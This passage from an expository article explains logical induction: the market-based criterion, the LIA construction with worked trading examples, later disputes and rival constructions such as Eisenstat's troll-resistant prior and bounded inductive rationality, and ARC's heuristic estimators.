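| 100 | $50 | $50 | no longer open |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | no longer open |

The lowest value in any open world on any day is −$49.50, and the highest values grow without bound, so the trader exploits the market. If the proof came out on day 10^100 instead, the trader could lose far more in the meantime, but the values would still have a lower bound. If the process never settled the sentence, there would be no lower bound, and buying a share every day would not count as exploitation.

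A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5.

| φ | ψ | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | $15 |
| true | false | $5 |
| false | true | $5 |
| false | false | −$5 |

When the process publishes "φ or ψ", it rules out the last row, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. Neither φ nor ψ appears on the list, so nobody ever learns which shares pay out. A single purchase does not exploit the market, because its value never exceeds $15. But if the prices stay the same and the trader buys again every day, it is at least $5,000 ahead on day 1,000, provided that the process has published "φ or ψ" by then. If ψ is the negation of φ, the last row is ruled out from the start, and the trader takes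 no risk even on the first day.

The lower bound excludes traders that win only by raising their stakes. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on, making $2, $20, $200 and so on. But if the sentence might still be false, the trader could be $4 down before the first sale, $38 before the second and $378 before the third. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market. A trader that also buys low and sells high but never holds more than one share, like the one in the proof of Gaifman and Snir's convergence theorem, does exploit the market.

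The condition on winnings is looser, since they only need to grow without limit in worlds that remain open. Suppose the price of an independent sentence is 50 cents on the first day and halves daily. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total. By day 1,000, it is about $999 ahead in the worlds where the sentence is true. The trader may never be paid, but it still exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot let the price of an independent sentence fall to 0.

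### Sentences about their own prices

A strategy can respond to the same day's prices, so the market has to account for the traders' responses when setting prices. In *Market Logic I*, a later restatement of the idea, a market-maker sets the prices each day and can predict exactly what the traders would do at any prices. But if strategies could respond to prices in any way, there might be no safe price.

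For each day n, Gödel's method gives a sentence χ_n that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". A trader who buys one share of χ_n if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sells one, makes at least 50 cents at any price. If the price is 49 cents, χ_n is true and the trader makes 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ_n is false and the trader makes 50 cents by selling a worthless share.

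The deductive process will eventually settle χ_n, because a program can compute the price. If the trader waits for this before betting on another such sentence, it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and its winnings grow forever. No market could then satisfy the criterion.

The definition excludes this trader because its order jumps from buying one share to selling one as the price reaches 50 cents. The permitted formulas are all continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the order only slightly. A permitted strategy can approximate the jump, for example by buying one share at 49 cents or less, selling one at 51 cents or more, and buying 100 × (0.5 − price) shares in between, where the price is in dollars and a negative result means selling.

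| Price of χ_n | Trade | χ_n | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 cents | buy 1 | true | 51 cents |
| 49.9 cents | buy 0.1 | true | 5.01 cents |
| 50 cents | none | false | 0 |
| 50.1 cents | sell 0.1 | false | 5.01 cents |
| 51 cents | sell 1 | false | 51 cents |

The market can now set the price at 50 cents, and the trader makes nothing. Narrowing the range over which the trader switches from buying to selling does not help, since a continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero at some price in between.

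Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity to mean that the trader sees prices only to a finite precision. Christiano's reflection principle avoided the same paradox similarly, by giving the reasoner very precise but not exact knowledge of her own probabilities. According to MIRI, a logical inductor's prices for sentences like χ_n end up extremely close to 50 cents, and no polynomial-time method can determine which are slightly above and which slightly below.

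Other definitions of a trader would also work. For instance, traders might receive random samples of "true" and "false" for each sentence, drawn with the market's probabilities, instead of seeing the prices.

### Why polynomial time

Every computable market would lose to a trader with unlimited time, even if the trader's strategy had to be continuous. The trader could run the market's own program, find out the price of χ_n, and then write "buy one share" or "sell one share" into its strategy as a fixed order, which is continuous because it does not depend on prices. The definition therefore needs some limit on the traders' time, and the market has to spend more time computing its prices than any of its traders can. In particular, no logical inductor can compute all its prices for the sentences χ_n in polynomial time.

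The particular limit on running time matters less. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. For example, a polynomial-time program that uses the output of another still runs in polynomial time. They say that a stricter limit, such as n² steps on day n, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

Limiting the traders also leaves some inconsistencies unexploited. A comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* illustrates how hard it can be to recognise a Dutch book. Suppose someone sells tickets on 100 sentences for 1/101 of a dollar each, and each ticket pays a dollar if its sentence is true. She takes in about 99 cents, so she is certain to lose money if at least one of the sentences has to be true. Each sentence specifies whether three atomic facts hold, such as "p and not q and r". For large sets of such sentences, checking whether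 they cover every possibility is as hard as a well-known problem for which nobody has found an efficient method. A reasoner can keep making mistakes of this kind and remain a logical inductor, as long as no efficient trader can find enough of them.

In the comments under Yuan's post, Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use to judge conjectures can be written as two matching lists of sentences that a program produces quickly. Benson-Tilsen replied that if mathematicians have some procedure for making creative leaps, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it too. The market's probabilities would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. The argument is plausible for a method that keeps working on an endless supply of questions. But a trader whose method yields only a few hundred good guesses makes a limited profit, and the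 criterion does not require the market to learn from it.

### Why inconsistent worlds stay open

Propositional consistency is a weak condition because it treats a sentence that begins with "for all" or "there is" as a single unit. A world can therefore make "for all x, F(x)" true and F(7) false until the deductive process outputs "if for all x, F(x), then F(7)". So the process has to output the laws of logic for "for all" and "there is" along with the consequences of PA's axioms.

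The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books describes a similar choice in the classical theory, where some versions require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, others about all logical truths, and others about all necessary truths. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015) proposes that a person is incoherent if she would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. The open worlds resemble interpretations in which "and", "or" and "not" keep their usual meanings but quantified sentences can mean anything the published theorems allow.

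Garrabrant and colleagues also count worlds that are inconsistent with PA, as long as the theorems published so far do not rule them out. No program can tell which worlds are consistent with PA, and if only those counted, a trader who bought theorems would appear to take no risk, however long the proofs took to arrive. Suppose that on each day n a trader buys one share of a new theorem for 50 cents, and that the process publishes this theorem on day 2^n. By day 1,000, the trader is $500 ahead in every world consistent with PA. But the process has published only nine of the theorems, and in the open world where the other 991 are false, the trader is $491 down. This loss keeps growing, so the trader does not exploit the market.

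The market still fails the criterion, because another trader can buy one share at a time, waiting for each theorem to be proved before buying the next share. This trader buys on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, never has more than 50 cents at risk, and makes 50 cents on each share. Its winnings grow without limit, but they reach only $2 by day 65,536, and the next 50 cents arrives on day 2^65,536. A market can therefore misprice these theorems for a very long time before losing much money to such a trader.

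### Why the deductive process matters

In the definition, a share's value depends only on which worlds the deductive process has not ruled out, not on which sentences are true. The same market can therefore satisfy the criterion relative to one process and fail it relative to another.

For example, a logical inductor for PA might end up pricing "PA is consistent" at about 80 cents. PA does not prove this sentence, but the usual axioms of set theory do. A trader who bought a share every day at that price would exploit the market relative to a process that publishes the theorems of set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore speak of a logical inductor "over" a theory, meaning that the process eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with the theory, at whatever speed.

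If the deductive process ever published a contradiction, no world would be consistent with its output, and no trader's net worth would count from that day on. Each trader's net worth on the earlier days would be bounded, so no trader could exploit any market, and any prices would satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the theory is consistent.

The sentences can be about things other than mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, if one numbers the atomic sentences, the algorithm receives only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". Some numbers could stand for sentences of arithmetic and others for the pixels of a webcam image, and the same market would have to predict both.

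## How a logical inductor is built

Garrabrant and colleagues produce a logical inductor with an algorithm they call LIA. It simulates the traders, uses their formulas to work out what they would order at any given prices, and sets prices at which none of them can make unlimited money.

LIA has three parts. MarketMaker finds prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing, Budgeter limits a trader's losses, and TradingFirm combines many budgeted traders into one.

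### Prices that defeat one trader

Suppose first that there is only one trader, and that its order for the day concerns k sentences. Each price is between 0 and 1, so a price list for these sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Now move every point of the cube by the following rule:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the trader orders at the old prices,

except that a price stops when it reaches 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it is odd to add shares to prices, but the rule does what they need. The order is a continuous formula, so nearby points move to nearby points. Brouwer's theorem holds for cubes as well as discs, so at least one point stays where it is. At that point, one of three things is true of each sentence:

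- The trader orders no shares of it.
- The trader buys shares, and the price is a dollar. A share never pays more than that.
- The trader sells shares, and the price is 0. It receives nothing and may owe a dollar per share.

The trader therefore gains nothing in any world. *Bounded oracle induction* notes that Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, and rebuilds the algorithm from a device whose existence is proved using Kakutani's theorem.

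A program may be unable to write down these prices exactly. For example, a trader who orders ½ − p² shares at price p stops trading only at √½, or about 0.7071, which is irrational. MarketMaker therefore allows a small error. On day n it looks for prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. On day 5 the limit is about 3 cents, and a price of 70 cents is good enough, since the trader buys a hundredth of a share and gains at most 0.3 cents. On day 10 the limit is about 0.1 cents, so MarketMaker needs a closer price, such as 70.5 cents.

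MarketMaker finds such prices by going through all lists of fractions between 0 and 1 and testing each list against the 2^k ways of making the k sentences true or false. The search always ends because the trader's largest possible gain changes continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so every list of fractions close enough to that point passes the test. Over all days together, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar, in any world, so it cannot exploit these prices.

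MarketMaker uses no logic. It even tests for gains in worlds where φ and "not φ" are both true. But suppose a trader orders 1 − P(φ) − P(not φ) shares of each sentence. The trader buys both when their prices add up to less than a dollar and sells both when they add up to more, so MarketMaker has to choose prices that add up to almost exactly a dollar. Prices of 50 and 50 cents would work, as would 30 and 70, and MarketMaker uses the first acceptable prices its search reaches.

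### A limit on losses

Adding up the orders of several traders and applying MarketMaker to the total isn't enough. If one trader makes 50 cents a day and another loses 60, together they lose 10 cents a day, so MarketMaker wouldn't need to change the prices, even though the first trader is exploiting them.

Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. It looks at the trader's holdings on each earlier day, in every world that was open on that day. If they were ever worth −b dollars or less, Budgeter cancels today's order and all later ones. Otherwise it multiplies today's order by the smallest value, over all worlds open today, of

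1 / max(1, today's loss / money left).

The money left in a world is b plus the trader's net worth in that world before today's trade. If the trader can afford today's loss in every open world, the factor is 1 and the order stays the same.

Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has spent 70 cents on shares that may turn out to be worthless, and now orders another share for 60 cents. In the worst open world it has 30 cents left, so Budgeter halves the order. With the full order, the trader could have lost $1.30, which is more than its budget, so Budgeter cancels all its orders from the next day on. The scaling factor, here one half, depends continuously on today's prices, and the permitted formulas can express it because they allow division by a number that is at least 1.

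Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses the deductive process. When the process publishes a theorem, fewer worlds remain open, and a trader who bet on the theorem no longer has to allow for losing that bet. But the theorem may be published too late to help. The earlier trader who bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day could be $49.50 down before the proof came out on day 100. A $50 budget never restricts this trader, but a $49 budget forces it to stop after day 98, and it cannot resume when the proof appears.

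### Combining all the traders

No program can tell, for every other program, whether it runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm avoids this problem by listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm counts this as an order for no shares. Every pair therefore gives a polynomial-time trader, and every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list. Trader k starts trading on day k, so TradingFirm has to consider only n traders on day n.

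Nobody knows in advance which budget a trader needs, so TradingFirm uses a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by a weight of 1/2^(k+b), then adds up the results. The weights for trader 1's copies are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The weights add up to 1/4 for trader 2 and 1/8 for trader 3.

A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the combined trader can lose at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b. The sum of b/2^b is 2 and the sum of 1/2^k is 1, so the total is $2.

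A program can write down the combined order even though there are infinitely many copies. It can use a trader's formulas to calculate an upper limit on what the trader could have lost so far. All copies with budgets above that limit place the same order, so the program can treat them as one copy and add up their weights.

Traders don't need their own probabilities for most sentences. Suppose one trader orders 1 − P(φ) − P(not φ) shares of both φ and "not φ", as before, and another orders 0.3 − P(φ) shares of φ. Whatever their weights, the combined order is zero only if φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 70. Neither trader's rule sets a price for "not φ" on its own. The first rule can work without any information about what φ means, and the second without any logic. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from the usual methods of combining forecasters, in which each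 forecaster makes its own predictions. The example also suggests how one algorithm can learn both frequencies and logical relations, since some traders can enforce the frequencies and others the relations.

### One day of the algorithm

On day n, LIA has its own earlier price lists and the theorems published so far. It then does the following:

1. Run the first n traders on the list, each for its permitted time, and collect their strategies for today.
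2. For each trader and each budget, cancel the strategy if the trader's holdings could already have lost the whole budget on an earlier day. Otherwise attach the factor that keeps today's loss within the budget.
3. Multiply each strategy by its weight and add them up.
4. Search through lists of fractional prices until the combined strategy gains at most 1/2^n dollars in every world.
5. Publish these prices, and give every sentence that the combined strategy doesn't trade a price of 0.

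The price of Goldbach's conjecture may therefore stay at 0 for many days, until a trader on the list places an order for it. This does no lasting harm, because the price can rise later.

### Why no trader can exploit the prices

Suppose a polynomial-time trader, number k on the list, exploited LIA's prices. TradingFirm ignores the trader's orders before day k, but this changes the trader's net worth by only a bounded amount, so its remaining trades would still exploit the prices. The possible losses from these trades are bounded, so some budget b is large enough never to restrict them. The copy of the trader with that budget makes exactly the same trades from day k on.

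The combined trader holds 1/2^(k+b) of whatever this copy holds, and all its other copies together can lose at most $2. In every open world, therefore,

net worth of the combined trader ≥ (net worth of the copy) / 2^(k+b) − 2.

The copy's net worth has no upper limit, so the combined trader's has none either. The combined trader can never be more than $2 down, so it exploits the prices too. But MarketMaker chose the prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all days. This is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time trader exploits LIA's prices.

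The same inequality limits how much a trader can win. Since the combined trader's net worth stays below $1, the copy's net worth stays below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is $98,304 for trader 10 with a budget of $5, and about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars for trader 100 with a budget of $1.

### A market with one sentence

A small market shows how prices respond to losses. Trader A is first on the list, with a total weight of 1/2, and orders 0.8 − p shares of φ at price p. Trader B is second, with a weight of 1/4, and orders 0.2 − p shares. Leaving out MarketMaker's rounding, the price is the one at which their combined order is zero:

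½ × (0.8 − p) + ¼ × (0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p = 0, so p = 0.6.

At 60 cents, A wants to buy 0.2 shares and B wants to sell 0.4. After weighting, each order comes to 0.1 shares, so the two cancel. The price is a weighted average of A's 80 cents and B's 20 cents, with A counting twice as much as B.

Suppose the deductive process has already published φ when A and B start trading, so only worlds in which φ is true are still open. B sells 0.4 shares a day for 60 cents each and owes a dollar on each, so it loses 16 cents a day. On the seventh day its losses pass $1, and Budgeter stops the copy with the $1 budget, which had half of B's weight. When its losses pass $2, the copy with the $2 budget stops, and B's weight halves again.

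| B's losses so far | B's weight | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|
| less than $1 | 1/4 | 60 cents |
| $1 to $2 | 1/8 | 68 cents |
| $2 to $3 | 1/16 | 73.3 cents |
| $3 to $4 | 1/32 | 76.5 cents |
| $10 to $11 | 1/4096 | 79.97 cents |

A makes money throughout, but its weight stays at 1/2 because LIA does not increase a trader's weight when it profits. If φ were still unpublished, A could lose money too, since φ might be false. Both traders would then gradually lose their copies with small budgets, and A would not get its copies back if φ later turned out to be a theorem.

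In this market the price never rises above 80 cents, even though φ is certain, because A will not pay more. Suppose trader C now takes B's place, also with a weight of 1/4, and orders 1 − p shares of φ. The price starts at 86.7 cents, and now A sells shares at a loss. A loses less than a cent a day at first, so its first dollar lasts about 113 days. The price reaches 96 cents after about 325 days and takes about 1,190 days to pass 99 cents. As the price approaches a dollar, A loses less on each share it sells, so its remaining weight shrinks more and more slowly.

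If C instead ordered one whole share of φ whatever the price, it would correct the price to a dollar at once. Its weighted order would be for a quarter of a share, and A would sell only a tenth of a share even at a dollar, so the combined order would still be to buy.

### Running time and the speed of learning

Garrabrant and colleagues designed LIA to make the proofs clear and say that it is not for practical use. They call its running time "abysmal" but give no formula for it, and it depends on the order in which LIA lists traders and fractions. If the combined strategy trades 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only whole cents, there are about 10^40 price lists, and each may need testing in about a million worlds. Later days require greater precision and usually involve more sentences. There is also no obvious way to make the algorithm concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

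A useful trader may also start very late. If the list orders programs by length, a 50-bit program is in about the 10^15th place, so it starts on about day 10^15, with a weight of about 1/2^(10^15). Moving it to the front of the list would help, but would push other traders back.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA with Solomonoff's prior, which no program can compute but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They hope LIA's way of combining traders will also lead to usable algorithms.

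The limit on winnings also limits the number of days on which a published theorem can be underpriced. Suppose that trader 20 starts after the theorem is published and buys a share each day the price is 99 cents or less, with an order that shrinks to zero just above that price. It takes no risk, so a budget of $1 is enough, and it can never win more than about $6.3 million. It makes at least a cent on each share, so the price can be 99 cents or less on at most about 630 million days after it starts. This does not limit when those days occur.

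No program can calculate, for any given sentence φ and margin of error, a day after which φ's price stays within that margin of a dollar if φ is a theorem of PA. This holds for every logical inductor over PA, however efficient. If a program could calculate such days, another program could decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof of φ. The other would look for a margin and a day, later than the one calculated for that margin, on which the price is below a dollar by more than the margin. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, φ's price converges to something below a dollar, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, so the second search succeeds. Since no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, no program can calculate these days.

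Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days it needs to learn. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives an extreme example. If we keep only certain days of an ordinary logical inductor, spaced further and further apart, the remaining price lists form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. This inductor learns more from one listed day to the next, but LIA would still have to compute the prices for all the days in between. Spending more time on each day can therefore reduce the number of days, but it cannot make the dates computable. If it could, we could calculate how long each of those days takes and use this to limit the total computing time, which the argument about the two searches rules out.

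Garrabrant and colleagues left the exact trade-off as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. People disagree about whether guarantees without such estimates are worth having.

### A small implementation

*Logical induction in Python* is a program that runs the algorithm on very small examples and, according to its description, puts simplicity before efficiency. The user supplies the traders, because enumerating all possible programs would make even a small test impractical. In one test, the only trader buys a sentence below 80 cents and sells it above that price, and the program's search correctly returns a price of 4/5.

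In another example, "the sky is blue" costs a dollar after the first update and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing, although the first sentence implies the second. The second update swaps the prices, which are then at least coherent for these two sentences. Neither result conflicts with the theory, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices on finitely many days are changed. Two updates with hand-picked traders can show that the algorithm's steps work, but not whether its prices anticipate proofs.

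## Disputes and rival constructions since 2016

The logical induction criterion tests a market against one deductive process, and a program can satisfy it by having that process built in. Suppose the process reports the tosses of a coin, and every toss is heads. A program that runs LIA on a built-in copy of these reports, and never reads the real ones, is a logical inductor relative to the process. But it would give the same prices if the coin came up tails from toss 1,001 onwards. Once the process had reported "toss 1,001 is tails", a trader could buy that sentence every day for almost nothing and keep making a profit indefinitely.

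One proposed remedy is to apply the criterion to the method instead of the prices. The method takes what the process has published so far and returns prices, and efficient traders must not be able to exploit those prices, whatever the process. The program with the built-in list fails this test. LIA passes because on day n it uses only the lists published by then, and the proof that no efficient trader can exploit it works for every process.

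Another complaint concerns the limit of the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices converge to a coherent assignment, but efficient traders can exploit the limiting prices even though they cannot exploit the changing ones. A market that charged those limiting prices from the first day would lose to some trader. Suppose, for example, that the deductive process never publishes anything about a fair coin, and the market always charges 1/2^n dollars for "the first n tosses are all heads". On day n, a trader buys one share of the nth of these sentences. It spends less than a dollar in total, but its winnings have no limit in the world where every toss is heads. The trader exploits these prices even though they may be exactly right for a fair coin. Other fixed coherent prices have the same weakness, since a trader can look for a sequence of tosses that they make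 cheap.

Defenders of the criterion find this puzzling but not damaging, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later prices more than its current ones. A weaker criterion allows fixed prices. An unpublished result, mostly by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, is supposed to show that the two criteria are equivalent for methods that must succeed with every deductive process. According to the public account, which was written from memory, the theorem may need further assumptions. If the result is right, the choice between the criteria matters only for programs tailored to a single deductive process.

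### Misleading with theorems

Demski asked what happens to a Bayesian reasoner when someone else chooses the order in which she learns theorems. His answer, summarized in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, is that if her prior is computable, a "troll" who announces only theorems can push her probability for a sentence up and down as often as he likes.

Let A be any sentence she is unsure about. The troll needs a sentence B that PA refutes, but to which she gives a probability of at least 0.4 on the assumption that A is false. To get one, he writes a self-referential program D that computes, to within 0.1, her probability for "D outputs 0" on that assumption. D outputs 1 if the result is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

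- If D outputs 1, PA refutes "D outputs 0", to which she gave at least 0.4.
- If D outputs 0, PA refutes "D does not output 0", to which she gave more than 0.4.

Either way the troll has his B. Since PA refutes B, it proves "if B then A", and he announces this theorem. She rules out the case where B is true and A is false, so "not A" loses at least 40 per cent of its probability and A loses nothing. If A started at 0.5, it rises to at least 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Her new probabilities are computable too, so he can write another program and do it again. After five theorems A has a probability of at least 0.92, and after ten it is above 0.99. Then he switches to theorems of the form "if B then not A" and brings it back down. (This assumes that her prior gives a positive probability to every sentence that a truth table does not refute, so that the theorems never make her certain.)

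The mathematician's mistake is to treat each theorem as if it had reached her by chance, when the troll chose it for its effect on her. Demski had already found that updating on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself, does not help.

Eisenstat's solution makes the order of the theorems part of the evidence. His prior draws sentences at random, as in Demski's random theories, but discards a sentence only if a truth table shows that the sentence conflicts with earlier ones. A program can check this, so the prior is computable. He treats the sequence of draws as the order in which theorems appear. When the reasoner learns a theorem, she updates on "the nth sentence to appear is this one". Her probability for φ becomes the chance that φ turns up if the drawing continues from the theorems that have appeared so far.

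As before, G(φ) is the chance of drawing φ in a single draw. As long as the published list settles neither φ nor "not φ", either of them could come next. Therefore

G(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − G(not φ),

whatever theorems the troll has announced.

Suppose the process can draw A, "not A" and eight other sentences, B₁ to B₈, each with probability 1/10, and has a negligible chance of drawing the theorems that link them. The troll can then do the following.

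| Theorems announced | Draws that make A true | Draws that make A false | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | not A | 1/2 |
| "if B₁ then A" | A, B₁ | not A | 2/3 |
| all eight of the form "if B then A" | A, B₁ to B₈ | not A | 9/10 |
| also all eight of the form "if B then not A" | A | not A | 1/2 |

The highest value, 9/10, is exactly the upper bound. By the last row the theorems have refuted all eight B's, so the troll has none left to use. The full language always has more sentences, but their chances of coming up add up to 1, so the combined chance of the unused ones keeps shrinking.

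The probabilities converge for the same reason. If the process never settles a sentence φ, there is a finite set of sentences so large that the chance of drawing anything outside it is tiny compared with G(φ). Further draws will then almost certainly reach φ before they reach any sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the set, so the published theorems eventually stop ruling out more of them. From then on, the probability of φ barely moves. The limit depends on which theorems eventually appear but not on their order, and if all the theorems of PA appear, the limit is coherent over PA.

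Eisenstat's prior shows that a computable Bayesian reasoner can resist a troll, but it does not learn frequencies. G never changes, so if nine of ten similar sentences turn out to be true, the eleventh keeps its old probability unless a published theorem connects it with the others. A logical inductor does learn frequencies, and its prices also converge whatever the order of the theorems, but it does not update by Bayes' theorem.

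### Choosing without knowing the answer

Garrabrant pointed out a problem with choosing whichever option a logical inductor assigns the highest expected value. If a reasoner never takes an option, she never sees a result that could correct her estimate of its value.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of probabilities. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent can only compute the digit, but the sensible choice is the 0.6. In another example, option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain, while a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it was about to choose would always prefer the other option, so no logically omniscient agent can follow the standard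 theory here.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions:

- The average of its estimates minus its rewards has a limit of at most 0, or at least eventually stays below any positive number.
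- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by taking its advice. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall towards minus infinity in the rounds where the agent turns it down.

For example, suppose that in round t the agent chooses between the 2^t-th binary digit of π and a sure payment x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. Since the payment always equals the promise, the agent may estimate less than x only finitely many times. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following this recommendation earns about 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the estimates must eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 1/2. In the limit, the agent must therefore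 estimate at least the larger of x and 1/2, and the first condition requires it to earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the payment when x is above 1/2 and the digit when x is below, with at most a vanishing share of exceptions.

The central theorem is that if a program can list the hypotheses, and each takes at most a constant multiple of g(t) steps in round t, then there is a BRIA that needs only g(t) steps times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Apart from trivial cases, no BRIA is as fast as its hypotheses.

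The construction holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts its bid as the estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for instance 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so a hypothesis that keeps losing auctions because it has too little money to bid what it promises must have lost an unlimited amount in tests. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards 0. Over the first million rounds, the allowances total about 24. Estimates can exceed rewards by no more than this in total, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.00002.

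When choosing between a₀ and a₁, a BRIA learns to take the guaranteed 1/2 nearly always. This fails the usual standard in machine learning, which compares an agent's rewards with what other options would have yielded. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have yielded 1/2 more. An agent can avoid this by choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomness.

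They also prove that two BRIAs playing a game against each other can settle into almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, they can learn to cooperate. This can happen if each player tests the advice to defect only when the other is also defecting, so that the test goes badly. But the theorem also allows patterns that leave both players barely better off than under constant defection, and the criterion gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

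A BRIA has estimates for its own decisions, but they need not be coherent as probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could ensure coherence. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that sometimes chooses at random or pseudorandomly.

### Arguments and track records

A logical inductor learns that the digits of π are evenly spread because traders who bet on this keep winning. Mathematicians often base such estimates on arguments instead. If n and n + 2 near N were prime independently, each with the usual probability of about 1/ln N, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Adding this up over all numbers gives infinity, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. Observing that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd then raises the estimate without any new data.

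In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu look for a general theory of estimates that follow from arguments, treating quantities as independent by default until an argument connects them. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Xu, describes the paper as formulating the problem.

The two approaches differ on a question from *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. The question is what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone has checked 1,000 of them, and 520 do.

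| Method | Estimate | Treatment of the unchecked numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 52% | like the checked ones |
| Heuristic estimator | 50.000002% | half are even, and the results so far have no bearing on them |
| Logical inductor | depends on its traders | as the traders with the best records predict |

The heuristic estimator counts only the 20 extra cases it has seen. Its estimate assumes that the average tends to one half, which mathematicians have proved, and that the results for different numbers are independent, which they have not proved. ARC says in its post that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This is too strong, because the hypothesis implies only that the totals for "even" and "odd" stay about as close as they would with independent coin tosses.

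The logical inductor would probably also end up near 50 per cent, because a trader who bets on 52 per cent eventually loses. But judging by a long record can produce high confidence in a false claim. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that at least half the numbers up to any n above 1 have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. Under the presumption of independence, the lead should switch infinitely often between numbers with an odd number of prime factors and numbers with an even number, as it does between heads and tails in coin tosses, so the conjecture should fail somewhere.

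The heuristic approach has the opposite weakness. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a function of n-bit inputs for which a rough argument suggests an average of 0. If the function returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs, a heuristic estimator puts the average at 100/2^n, because it has no argument connecting those inputs with the rest. If the function always returns 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator cannot use it until someone supplies it. A logical inductor can learn that the function keeps returning 1 without that explanation. It can also benefit from heuristic arguments, since a trader may bet on them, but they influence its probabilities only to the extent that those bets succeed.

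A track record is of little use for rare events. If three independent conditions each hold once in a million cases, all three hold once in 10^18. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million samples, while observing all three together takes about 10^18. ARC is interested in the subject because of such cases, as it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic.

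After 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a paper on whether heuristic estimators can satisfy a law of iterated expectations, under which, for ordinary probabilities, today's expectation equals the average of tomorrow's. By 2025 ARC had a more concrete goal, the "matching sampling principle". Running a function on 1/ε² random inputs (10,000 when ε = 0.01) estimates its average with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. According to the principle, every function of a given type has a short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well in about the same time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same function.

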